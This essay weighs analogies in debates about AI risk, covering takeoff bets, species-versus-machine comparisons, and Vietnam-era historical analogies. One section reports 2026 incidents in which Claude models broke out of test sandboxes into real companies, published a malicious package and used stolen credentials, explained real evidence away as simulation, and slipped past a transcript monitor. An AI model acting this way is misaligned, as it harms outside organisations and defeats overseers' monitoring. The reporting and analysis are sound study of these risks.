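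Events have supported him on that point so far. The leading systems of 2026 descend from the language models of 2021, and companies have spent more on them than on any other kind of AI. A neglected approach could still overtake them, but the field now has far more money and many more people looking for one.

### Scoring a view on the surprises alone

Christiano became frustrated during these conversations. According to a commenter on the transcript, Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view, and Christiano kept answering that it hadn't particularly surprised him. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky either to name similar events in advance and bet on them, or to stop talking as though he already had a record of successful predictions.

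He objected that Yudkowsky couldn't strengthen his case much by citing isolated events to which Christiano would have given a 10 percent chance, since such events should happen now and then. For them to count in his favor, Yudkowsky would have to say that he had given them a higher chance, and then accept that this would count against him whenever nothing dramatic happened.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that Christiano gives each of 20 research areas a 10 percent chance of a jump, that Yudkowsky gives each 30 percent, and that two areas jump. Counting only those two, the evidence favours Yudkowsky by a factor of (0.3/0.1)² = 9. Including the 18 areas without jumps multiplies that factor by (0.7/0.9)¹⁸, or about 0.011, so the evidence favours Christiano by about 10 to 1. Those 18 areas are easy to leave out because researchers rarely write papers to report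 that progress on a benchmark was about what everyone expected.

Yudkowsky complained in turn that Christiano spent too little time naming concrete possibilities and saying whether they fitted his view. When Yudkowsky asked how surprising it would be if one company released far better machine translation in 2022, Christiano answered that he would first need to learn how many people Google had working on translation and how much money it made. This answer is reasonable for someone who thinks that jumps depend on investment, but it means that other people can't easily tell what his view rules out.

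Yudkowsky sometimes recorded evidence against his own view. Two weeks before he raised EfficientZero, he posted a link that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer".

### The olympiad bet

They eventually found a short-term question on which they disagreed, which was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at under 8 percent and Yudkowsky at over 16 percent. They bet no money. Christiano wrote that if it happened, Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit, meaning that his probability was twice as high.

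In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. (Both solved five of the six problems and failed on the last. Christiano had separately given less than 4 percent to an AI solving the hardest problem, so he was right about that.)

Yudkowsky won, but an observer should not change their mind much. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought both men equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, a 67 percent chance that he is right. Someone who gave his view a 10 percent chance should raise that to 18 percent. It would take about seven such wins in a row to turn odds of 10 to 1 against him into odds of 10 to 1 in his favour. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

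Both men also thought the event unlikely, as did forecasters in a tournament the following year. Somebody who had said 50 percent would have beaten Yudkowsky by more than Yudkowsky beat Christiano, and that forecast was compatible with expecting smooth but faster progress. The result shows that AI got better at mathematics sooner than either man expected, but it is much weaker evidence about whether takeoff will be sudden.

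### A bend in the curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released data that bear more directly on the question. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, which measures how badly each one predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. You show the model the start of a text, such as "I really like", and note the probability it gives to the token (roughly, the word) that actually comes next. You do this for every token and average the negative logarithms:

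log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Lower is better. The figure covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. It leaves out later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to the results for the 13 published models, all measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second. The ratio depends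 on how you fit the lines, and the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

Someone who reads history as Yudkowsky does can say that the world's most closely watched and heavily funded industry has just produced a sharp bend that nothing in its own trend hinted at. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the vertical axis. He took the same position in 2021, that even with a perfectly smooth curve, you won't know where on it the dangerous ability sits.

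But he had also said in 2021, about GPT-2 and GPT-3, that you can learn almost nothing about how far ahead a model is from a percentage fall in loss. If so, you can't learn much from a sevenfold change in the rate of that fall either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, two earlier OpenAI models, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

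Someone on Christiano's side could reply that the bend appears in one company's series, and that METR found no matching break in two broad indices of what AI systems can do. However, in the curve that Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. There is also an ordinary explanation for OpenAI's bend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If that is right, the bend came from steady work by many people and looks sudden because the results came out together.

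The bend is also modest by the standard AI Impacts used. Nine months at the new rate lowers log-perplexity by about 0.117, which would have taken a little over five years at the old rate. That puts OpenAI between four and five years ahead of its trend, about half of Christiano's final estimate for Go. The series may also be less reliable than it appears. Mowshowitz notes that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI acknowledges having used only a small amount of text, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

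The ordinary explanation seems more likely than a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky described. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing almost no progress in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and a company that has fallen behind what it could have achieved can catch up quickly. But nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of the recent speed came from old ideas and how much from AI systems helping with the research.

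The dispute over scale also arises in work on capability indices. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, around the time when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments, nostalgebraist broke the industry's curve down by company. The 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist points out that each company sped up once, and that the industry as a whole did not speed up twice. Anthropic may have got the same gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI, rather than speeding up because AI agents helped with the research, as people have tended to assume.

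If that is right, Anthropic's speed-up is weaker evidence that AI has begun to improve itself. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the earlier pace because AI is doing the research. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

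Christiano's doubling test would then be hard to pass. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since the start of 2024, so it would have to grow by 83 percent in 2027 alone to complete a four-year doubling by the end of that year. If output keeps growing at its usual rate until superintelligent AI arrives and then doubles within a year, takeoff will have been fast by his definition, even though AI is already visibly speeding up research inside the companies that build it.

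## Choosing the kind of thing: rival species or built machine (2023 onwards)

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians, newspapers and concert-hall audiences were arguing about whether AI could wipe out humanity. They mostly argued about what kind of thing AI is, and few cared whether takeoff would look like the growth of an industry or like a single invention. Worried people compared AI to a new species more capable than ours, while others compared it to a jet engine, which engineers make safe by working on it for long enough.

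Each comparison contains an argument. Writing the argument out helps, because an example like gorillas can distract readers from a doubtful premise.

### Gorillas

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell described what he called the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell asked whether people could stay in charge of their own future once machines were much more intelligent than humans.

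Comparisons of AI to a more intelligent rival were common in 2023. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March that fighting a hostile superhuman AI would be like *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that May to speak freely about the danger, said he knew of very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to build a hostile machine. He argued that companies and armies will try many AI systems and keep the most competitive ones, so the systems that spread will tend to be good at gaining and keeping influence, whether or not that suits people.

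The shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. When one kind of thing is much more capable than another, the more capable kind decides what happens to the other.
2. AI will become much more capable than people.
3. AI will have aims of its own, which won't reliably include our welfare.
4. So AI will decide what happens to people, and we may not like the result.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, though people often argue about how soon the second will come true. Gorillas are at our mercy because people want timber, farmland and minerals. A chess program is far better at chess than any person, but it threatens nobody because it only chooses chess moves.

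The first premise also has less history behind it than you might expect. Humans have driven many species to extinction, but in nearly all the examples people give, humans are the more capable side. The examples show what a species with human appetites does to gorillas, which is little evidence about what a more capable thing with different aims would do. Hinton himself later pointed out that babies are an exception, because they have a good deal of control over their mothers. That arrangement works because mothers badly want their babies to do well, so it too depends on the aims of the more capable side.

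### Jet engines

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the machine comparison. In June 2023 he told The Hub, a Canadian news site, that making AI safe was an engineering problem, like making turbojets safe. He argued that nobody could have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one. Engineers later put an enormous amount of work into making turbojets safe, and now people fly without worrying.

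LeCun expected AI to develop in the same way. Researchers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them on isolated computers that could be switched off, and make them smarter in steps. If researchers couldn't make AI safe, they wouldn't build it. He gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people took seriously in the 1950s and then dropped as too dangerous.

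The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put more weight on where AI comes from. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published the same month, he wrote that evolution had not primed AI to fight for survival, as it had primed animals. AI is code that people write, own and control, and it is no more likely to come alive than your toaster. (He also compared people who worry about it to a cult.)

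Written out, the argument is:

1. People design, test and correct the machines they build, and they give up on the ones they can't make safe.
2. AI is a machine that people build, and it has no evolved drive to dominate anyone.
3. AI will remain correctable as it becomes more capable, so people will notice its faults in time and be able to fix them.
4. So people will make AI safe.

Here too the third premise matters most. When a jet engine fails, investigators can recover the wreckage and take apart another engine of the same model. An engine runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. And a crash leaves nearly all of humanity alive to learn from it. The history of jet engines is a good guide to AI only as long as these things are also true of AI.

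LeCun's optimism depended on AI moving to a different design. He told The Hub that language models of the ChatGPT type were "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would still be unsafe if scaling them up led to human-level intelligence, which he didn't expect. He bet that these models would disappear within five years, replaced by a more controllable design that he had proposed but not yet built. The five years run until 2028, but so far the leading systems are still descendants of those language models. So by his own account, his comparison with turbojets doesn't cover the machines that companies went on to build.

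### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a public debate in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead a call to pause the most advanced AI work. A week earlier, Taylor (2023) had reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun found the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

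Tegmark relied on the species comparison. In The Hub's interviews, recorded before the debate, he said that people had usually driven other species extinct as a by-product of something else, such as cutting down a rainforest to make money. An AI that relentlessly pursued a goal slightly different from ours could do the same to us. He also gave a version close to Hendrycks's, in which companies with AI chief executives and armies with AI generals would outcompete those without them, until people were neither in control nor needed.

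LeCun answered with a different species, the orangutan. He said that baboons and chimpanzees want to dominate one another because they live in hierarchies, but orangutans don't want to dominate anybody. Intelligence and the wish for power are therefore separate, and engineers can build one without the other. This is a good answer to anybody who thinks intelligent things automatically crave power, but not to Tegmark, whose rainforest example involves no such craving. Orangutans are critically endangered largely because people clear their forests, which doesn't require any wish to dominate them.

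Bengio argued directly for the premise about aims. He said that a system given any goal will find it useful to keep running until it achieves the goal, and to control its surroundings. A machine could therefore come to resist people without having evolved. He added that every earlier technology had been subservient because it could not think for itself. If Bengio is right, Andreessen's point about evolution is not very reassuring. But Bengio's argument applies only to systems that plan towards a goal and act on the plan, and he still needed to show that companies would build them.

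Mitchell thought nothing of the kind existed. She said AI systems had no desires and were tools that people use. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being a robot. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had suggested hiring someone and had typed everything in, because GPT-4 couldn't use the web. She took nearer harms such as disinformation and bias seriously, but the only existential threat from AI she found plausible was its use by bad actors, and she thought society had enough layers of protection to cope with that.

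Both sides also had to address whether AI would stay correctable. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, an automated summary of the recording, LeCun proposed building an AI as smart as a mouse and checking that it behaved before going further. In his opening statement, Tegmark had already objected to a tweet by LeCun saying that people would make AI safe by refining it step by step. Tegmark thought this might work for weaker technologies but not for superhuman AI, because the damage a technology can do grows with its power.

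Tegmark also used human products as examples. He told The Hub that drug companies in the 1950s had asked the public to trust them, and that governments stepped in only after bad medicines had killed many people. His dates are slightly off, because since 1938 American law has required safety checks before a new drug goes on sale. But that law followed the deaths of more than 100 people from a single medicine, so the history fits his point. After people had died, both drugs and jet engines became safer through testing and correction.

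In another exchange, the debaters pictured themselves in a boat that might be heading for a waterfall. Bengio warned of the waterfall, Mitchell doubted it existed, and LeCun was confident of finding a solution when they got closer. LeCun was on Mitchell's team but accepted much more of the other side's case than she did. He expected the danger to be manageable because people would work on it. Bengio replied that anyone who proposes a solution must think there is a problem.

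#### The votes

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers emailed ballots to ticket holders. The final result was 64 percent for and 36 percent against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

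Three points is a very small shift. If 500 people picked at random from the audience had returned the ballot, chance alone would typically have moved the result by about two points. The real voters weren't picked at random, and von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, notes that nobody outside knew how many people voted. The figures also don't support the announcement by Munk Debates (2023) that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, because the totals would look the same if 20 percent had switched in one direction and 17 percent in the other.

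It isn't clear what people were voting on, either. Tegmark told them that any chance above zero was enough to support the motion. LeCun called the risk negligible, comparable to that of being wiped out by an asteroid. Somebody who thought the chance was 1 percent could reasonably have voted for either side.

Von Wendt, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that their opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, had done well because everybody already knows that people have always feared new technology. The argument about subgoals takes longer to explain. His suspicion may be right, though one of his readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the better points.

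### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that people on both sides kept presenting comparisons as if they were arguments. Most of his examples came from people worried about AI, who had likened it to an alien species, an engineered virus and a sorcerer's broom. Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever.

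He accepted that the chimpanzee example shows something can look friendly and turn out to be dangerous, but said it doesn't show that this is likely, and that nobody had offered a reason to think AI was more like a chimpanzee than a dog. He had the same complaint about comparing AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. You could just as well compare training to how a person learns during a single lifetime.

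Barnett was equally critical of comparing AI to a toaster or to Google Maps. He noted that people worried about AI readily explained what was wrong with those comparisons, and he wanted them to judge their own as strictly. He thought comparisons were fine for explaining an idea or conveying what you have in mind. But he thought anyone using one as evidence should look for all the relevant cases, including those that don't suit their argument, and count how they turned out.

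Barnett then described the future he expected, though he insisted that this was a picture and not an argument. AI systems would learn from human data, take on jobs that people had shaped, and live among us as helpers and friends. Companies would inspect them and select the good ones, and engineering would determine how they behaved. One reader replied that calling this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends was only "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". The reply has some force, because Barnett assumes that systems that fit in well today will still fit in when they are more capable. Someone raising a young chimpanzee could make the same assumption and be wrong.

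Other readers defended comparisons on practical grounds. They argued that most people need something concrete to think about, so anyone who gives up comparisons will lose the public to opponents who still use them. One suggested always presenting a rival comparison next to your own and explaining why yours fits better. Another proposed that a good reference class is one that hardly anybody disputes, and that a comparison people can play reference class tennis with is only an analogy.

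By that rule, neither gorillas nor jet engines form a reference class for AI. That seems right, and it means neither can supply a base rate. Both comparisons can still suggest questions that people can investigate in actual AI systems. The gorilla comparison is a reason to ask whether AI systems have aims that go beyond their instructions, and the jet engine comparison is a reason to ask whether developers can find and fix faults in them.

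### Normal technology, or the end of everyone

Two works from 2025 made the strongest cases for the rival comparisons. In April, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejected the habit of treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they didn't mean that AI is unimportant. They meant the phrase as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat AI.

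A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that no class of past events could yield a probability of extinction from AI. They later put AI in a class with electricity for a more modest purpose, to predict how fast AI would spread. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric power because their owners had to reorganise them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, giving people time to adapt.

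Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished capability from power. A system can be very capable and still have little power if nobody gives it passwords, money or authority to act. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough AI will get power anyway, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful that people could withhold power from it. Like LeCun's, their argument depends on AI remaining correctable, but they said more than he did about how people would keep it that way.

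*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they moved too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "therefore AI is normal". It accepts that the effects may be gradual at first. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because slow adoption is little evidence of what a technology will do once everybody has it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* doubts that adoption will be slow. Profits and the race between the United States and China could lead people to remove obstacles to adoption, for example by setting up special economic zones with fewer restrictions.

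In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To show that a superintelligent AI could defeat us, they point to how easily a modern army would beat one from the 1800s, and to human dominance over every other animal. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, finds this part convincing, but the reviewer prefers the example of small children who plot against their parents. The reviewer says they nearly always fail because they don't know what gives them away, as when a parent saw superglue on the floor and on a five-year-old's hands.

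The example of parents and children is good evidence that capability matters. But the children are usually fine because their parents love them, so the example doesn't support the book's conclusion without a further premise about what AI will want. Yudkowsky and Soares supply that premise by arguing that nobody knows how to train an AI to want what we want, and that a superintelligence pursuing almost anything else it might want would kill us as a side effect, for instance if it had another use for the oxygen in the atmosphere.

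The reviewer thinks there is a gap one step earlier, where the book assumes that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals. In the reviewer's opinion, the book barely argues for this. According to The Argument, most people who disagree intelligently with Yudkowsky imagine a much better version of ChatGPT, which answers questions about cancer and clean energy and has no plans, rather than a hostile machine that we build and outwit.

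The gorilla comparison needs the same premise, and the reviewer doesn't think sceptics can rely on its being false. Companies were already selling "agents", systems that act on their own instead of just answering, and they wanted AI employees that could do everything human employees do. Someone may be able to build a superintelligence without long-term goals, but the companies were not trying very hard to do so.

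### Models that broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026 people got some evidence about both premises. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations.

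The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into another machine to find a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

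Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an account, which required an email address. Getting one seemed to require a phone number, which cost money, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use credentials for payment services. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials it obtained there to get into the company's database.

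In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to have believed that everything was simulated. In September it published a much longer assessment that took back part of this. It added a fourth incident, from January, and concluded that the models had been misaligned, both in explaining away evidence that the internet was real and in pursuing the task recklessly.

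Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the simulation look less plausible, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might do real harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

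#### Filing it under machines

People who favour the machine comparison can read the assessment as an accident report, in which somebody left a connection open, the equipment did what it was set up to do, and investigators found the fault. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide anything. It said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents.

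The repairs also seem to be working. In a recreated exercise that the models could solve only by doing something they weren't allowed to do, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent. In coding tasks that tempted models to break out of a closed environment, Mythos 5 tried to in 59 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

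Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models carried it out, but a model that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat for rewards did so in 38 percent of runs. An engineer would find this result encouraging, since it suggests that bad training causes the behaviour and that better training can prevent it.

#### Filing it under species

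Someone who prefers the species comparison can point out how closely the PyPI incident follows Bengio's and Tegmark's descriptions. Nobody told Mythos 5 to look for money or a phone number. It pursued them because they were useful for the task, which is how Bengio said machines would acquire new goals. It had no prior information about the security company whose database it entered. It harmed the company in roughly the way that people who only want timber harm the animals in a rainforest.

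The misconfiguration explains only part of what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and it still took unauthorised actions.

The incidents also count against some of what the sceptics said in 2023. LeCun had told The Hub that the best systems could hardly run for an hour without crashing, and that dangerous AI wouldn't arise through carelessness alone. The runs in these incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and the models were on the internet because of carelessness. Mitchell's account of GPT-4 was correct, but no human was suggesting Mythos 5's next steps.

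#### What the incidents say about the two premises

The phrase "aims of its own" can mean two things. An AI might choose ends that nobody gave it, which Anthropic found no sign of, or it might pursue the end it was given by means that nobody approved, which the models plainly did. Tegmark's rainforest comparison requires only unapproved means, while Yudkowsky's picture of a hostile civilisation requires an AI that chooses its own ends. The incidents therefore support the milder version of the species comparison but barely affect the case for the stronger one.

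The evidence is mixed on whether AI stays correctable. Anthropic found the fault and reduced it, but only after the damage. Its tests before release hadn't indicated anything so severe, and the two organisations it first managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins. It never found a single root cause. Progress wasn't steady either, since Mythos 5 explained away evidence more often than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Barnett expected engineering to determine how AI systems behave, but so far it does so rather loosely.

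Two of the findings have no equivalent in the history of jet engines. Anthropic has an automated monitor that checks transcripts for reckless behaviour after the fact. On the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

In the recreation of the PyPI incident, the newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They therefore improved on the test, but it can't show what they would do if they mistook the real internet for another simulation.

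## The same dispute in foreign policy: Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu

People argued from rival historical cases long before they debated AI risk. Political scientists have studied this habit most closely in foreign policy, and their standard example is the American decision to send a large army to Vietnam in 1965. Notes survive of what the president's advisers told him in private, and the outcome of the war is well known. *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, is the fullest study of the decision.

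Three past events dominated the argument. At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and a world war began within a year. In 1950 Communist North Korea invaded South Korea, and American troops fought for three years to save the South. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese Communists overran a French garrison, and France soon gave up its war in Indochina.

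### The Cabinet Room, 21 July 1965

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, wanted to add about 100,000 soldiers to the 75,000 already in Vietnam. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, President Lyndon Johnson asked whether anyone disagreed, and only George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued for a different course.

Ball asked whether the guerrillas might avoid big battles, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler replied that if the Americans kept harassing them, the guerrillas would have to fight somewhere. After lunch Ball showed Johnson a chart relating American casualties in Korea to public support for that war. Support had settled at about 50 percent. Ball expected a long war that America couldn't win. He proposed making demands that South Vietnam's government would refuse, so that it would ask the Americans to leave, and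 he admitted that the Communists would then take over.

Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, answered that staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war. He saw a similarity to "our indolence at Munich". The notes don't show anyone questioning this.

Johnson himself asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, where two American divisions were still stationed. Bundy said the two weren't analogous, because Korea had a settled status quo. (The notes don't make clear whether this was McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, or his brother William, who also attended.) Even so, Khong thinks Korea shaped the policy more than any other comparison did. One of the comparison's main advocates was Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who had been in charge of East Asian affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began.

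Both sides therefore drew on the Korean War. Supporters of McNamara's plan remembered that American troops had saved the South, while Ball remembered what the war had done to public opinion at home.

Ball told the Boston broadcaster WGBH (1981) that his doubts came partly from working with the French during Dien Bien Phu. He said he had warned President Kennedy in 1961 that America might have 300,000 men in Vietnam within five years, and that Kennedy had told him he was "crazier than hell". American forces passed that number in 1966. The story relies on Ball's memory twenty years later, but the papers he wrote in 1964 and 1965 show that he already had doubts by then.

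George Ball was right about the outcome, but the reference class he gave Johnson at the meeting was too broad. He doubted that a Western army could win in an Asian jungle, but the British had done roughly that in Malaya by 1960. His memo three weeks earlier, *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (1965), was more careful. It said nobody had shown that a white army could win a jungle war that was also a civil war, among a population whose refusal to cooperate gave the other side much better intelligence. Malaya is a weaker objection to the memo's claim, because the British had more help from the population.

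### Six things an analogy does

Khong defines a historical analogy as an inference that two events which agree in one respect may also agree in another. He writes it as a proportion:

AX : BX :: AY : BY

Lodge knew that Western indolence at Munich had preceded a world war, and he thought he saw the same indolence over Vietnam, so he inferred that a world war would start there. But the analogy doesn't show that indolence caused the first war, or that it would cause another. In *Beware of Munich* (2021), Khong points out that the usual lesson of Munich assumes without proof that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler.

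Khong argues that an analogy can do six things for someone making a decision. It can define the situation, indicate the stakes and suggest what to do. It can also help to judge an option, by predicting whether it will succeed, saying whether it is morally right and warning of its dangers. Here is how Korea and the French war did this work in 1965:

| Question | Answer from Korea | Ball's answer |
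|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | One state is attacking another | A guerrilla war that is also a civil war |
| What is at stake? | Allies' trust, and the next country to fall | Less than officials think |
| What should America do? | Send troops | Cut its losses |
| Will troops succeed? | Yes, they saved South Korea | No, the French lost |
| Is sending them right? | Yes, it defends a victim | He had no moral objection |
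| What could go wrong? | China may join in | Casualties will create pressure for a bigger war |

The other answers in each column depend on the top one. If North Vietnam was simply invading its neighbour, Korea was a reasonable guide to most of the others. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that outside Communist powers directed the Korean conflict, whereas the Vietnam conflict had local roots. Someone who accepts this can think that America was right in 1950 to see the Korean conflict as directed from outside, and wrong to see Vietnam the same way.

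### Did the comparisons decide anything?

Khong used declassified papers and interviews with senior officials, including Ball, Rusk and both Bundys, to try to show that officials in 1965 hadn't chosen a policy first and then looked for a precedent.

Part of Khong's evidence is that officials used analogies in private, which leaders would have little reason to do if they wanted them only to persuade the public. He counted private uses separately from public ones. Lodge mentioned Munich in a closed meeting, and Johnson, while he was deciding, wrote himself a note that said "To give in = another Munich". His friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that it was not another Munich.

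Khong also looked at why Johnson chose a gradual build-up on the ground when he could have bombed North Vietnam much more heavily. Munich could justify either option, since both were ways to resist. Korea helps to explain the choice, because China had entered that war when American troops advanced towards its border. An official with Korea in mind would want to send soldiers without provoking China.

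This is Khong's better argument, since a slogan for the public doesn't need to match the details of a plan, but it isn't conclusive. China had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, so officials might have wanted to be careful even without memories of Korea. And those who spoke to Khong in the 1980s were explaining a lost war two decades later, and may have found it comfortable to remember a sincere mistake about history.

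The contrary view is that leaders make a choice for other reasons and then search history for something that supports it. The political scientist Ole Holsti, in his praise for Hemmer's *Which Lessons Matter?*, quotes and rejects this view of history as a "grab bag". The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* similarly suggests that people who use analogies are typically motivated reasoners already.

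The meeting of 21 July offers this view some support. Before Johnson arrived, his advisers were already discussing when to announce the decision and how to present it to Congress. Johnson also told Ball that leaving would break the word of three presidents, a reason that needed no analogy. Speaking in public a week later, according to the transcript at UMass Boston, he said that Americans learned from Hitler at Munich that "success only feeds the appetite of aggression", and then recalled the three presidents' promises.

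Such comparisons can help leaders win public support. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (2024), Blair, Lendway and Schwartz ran three experiments with 4,444 Americans, who read about a president's response to a foreign policy problem. The share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher when he justified it with a historical analogy than when he used no analogy. Analogies were more persuasive than appeals to gut feeling, but no more persuasive than other reasoned justifications, such as citing experts.

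Still, Johnson's note to himself suggests that he believed in the comparison, and he wrote in his memoirs that he had been convinced a retreat would open the path to a third world war (*Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*). But he might have sent the troops even if nobody had mentioned Munich. Khong has a strong case that analogies were part of how these officials thought, and a weaker one that they changed the result.

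### Churchill Hall and Rusk Hall

An experiment can distinguish the two explanations more clearly, because its participants have no earlier decision to defend. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democratic country. He asked them what the United States should do.

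The essential facts were the same for everyone, but Gilovich added irrelevant details to remind some students of the Second World War and others of Vietnam. In the Second World War version, for example, the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fled in railway boxcars. In the Vietnam version, the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall and the refugees fled in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

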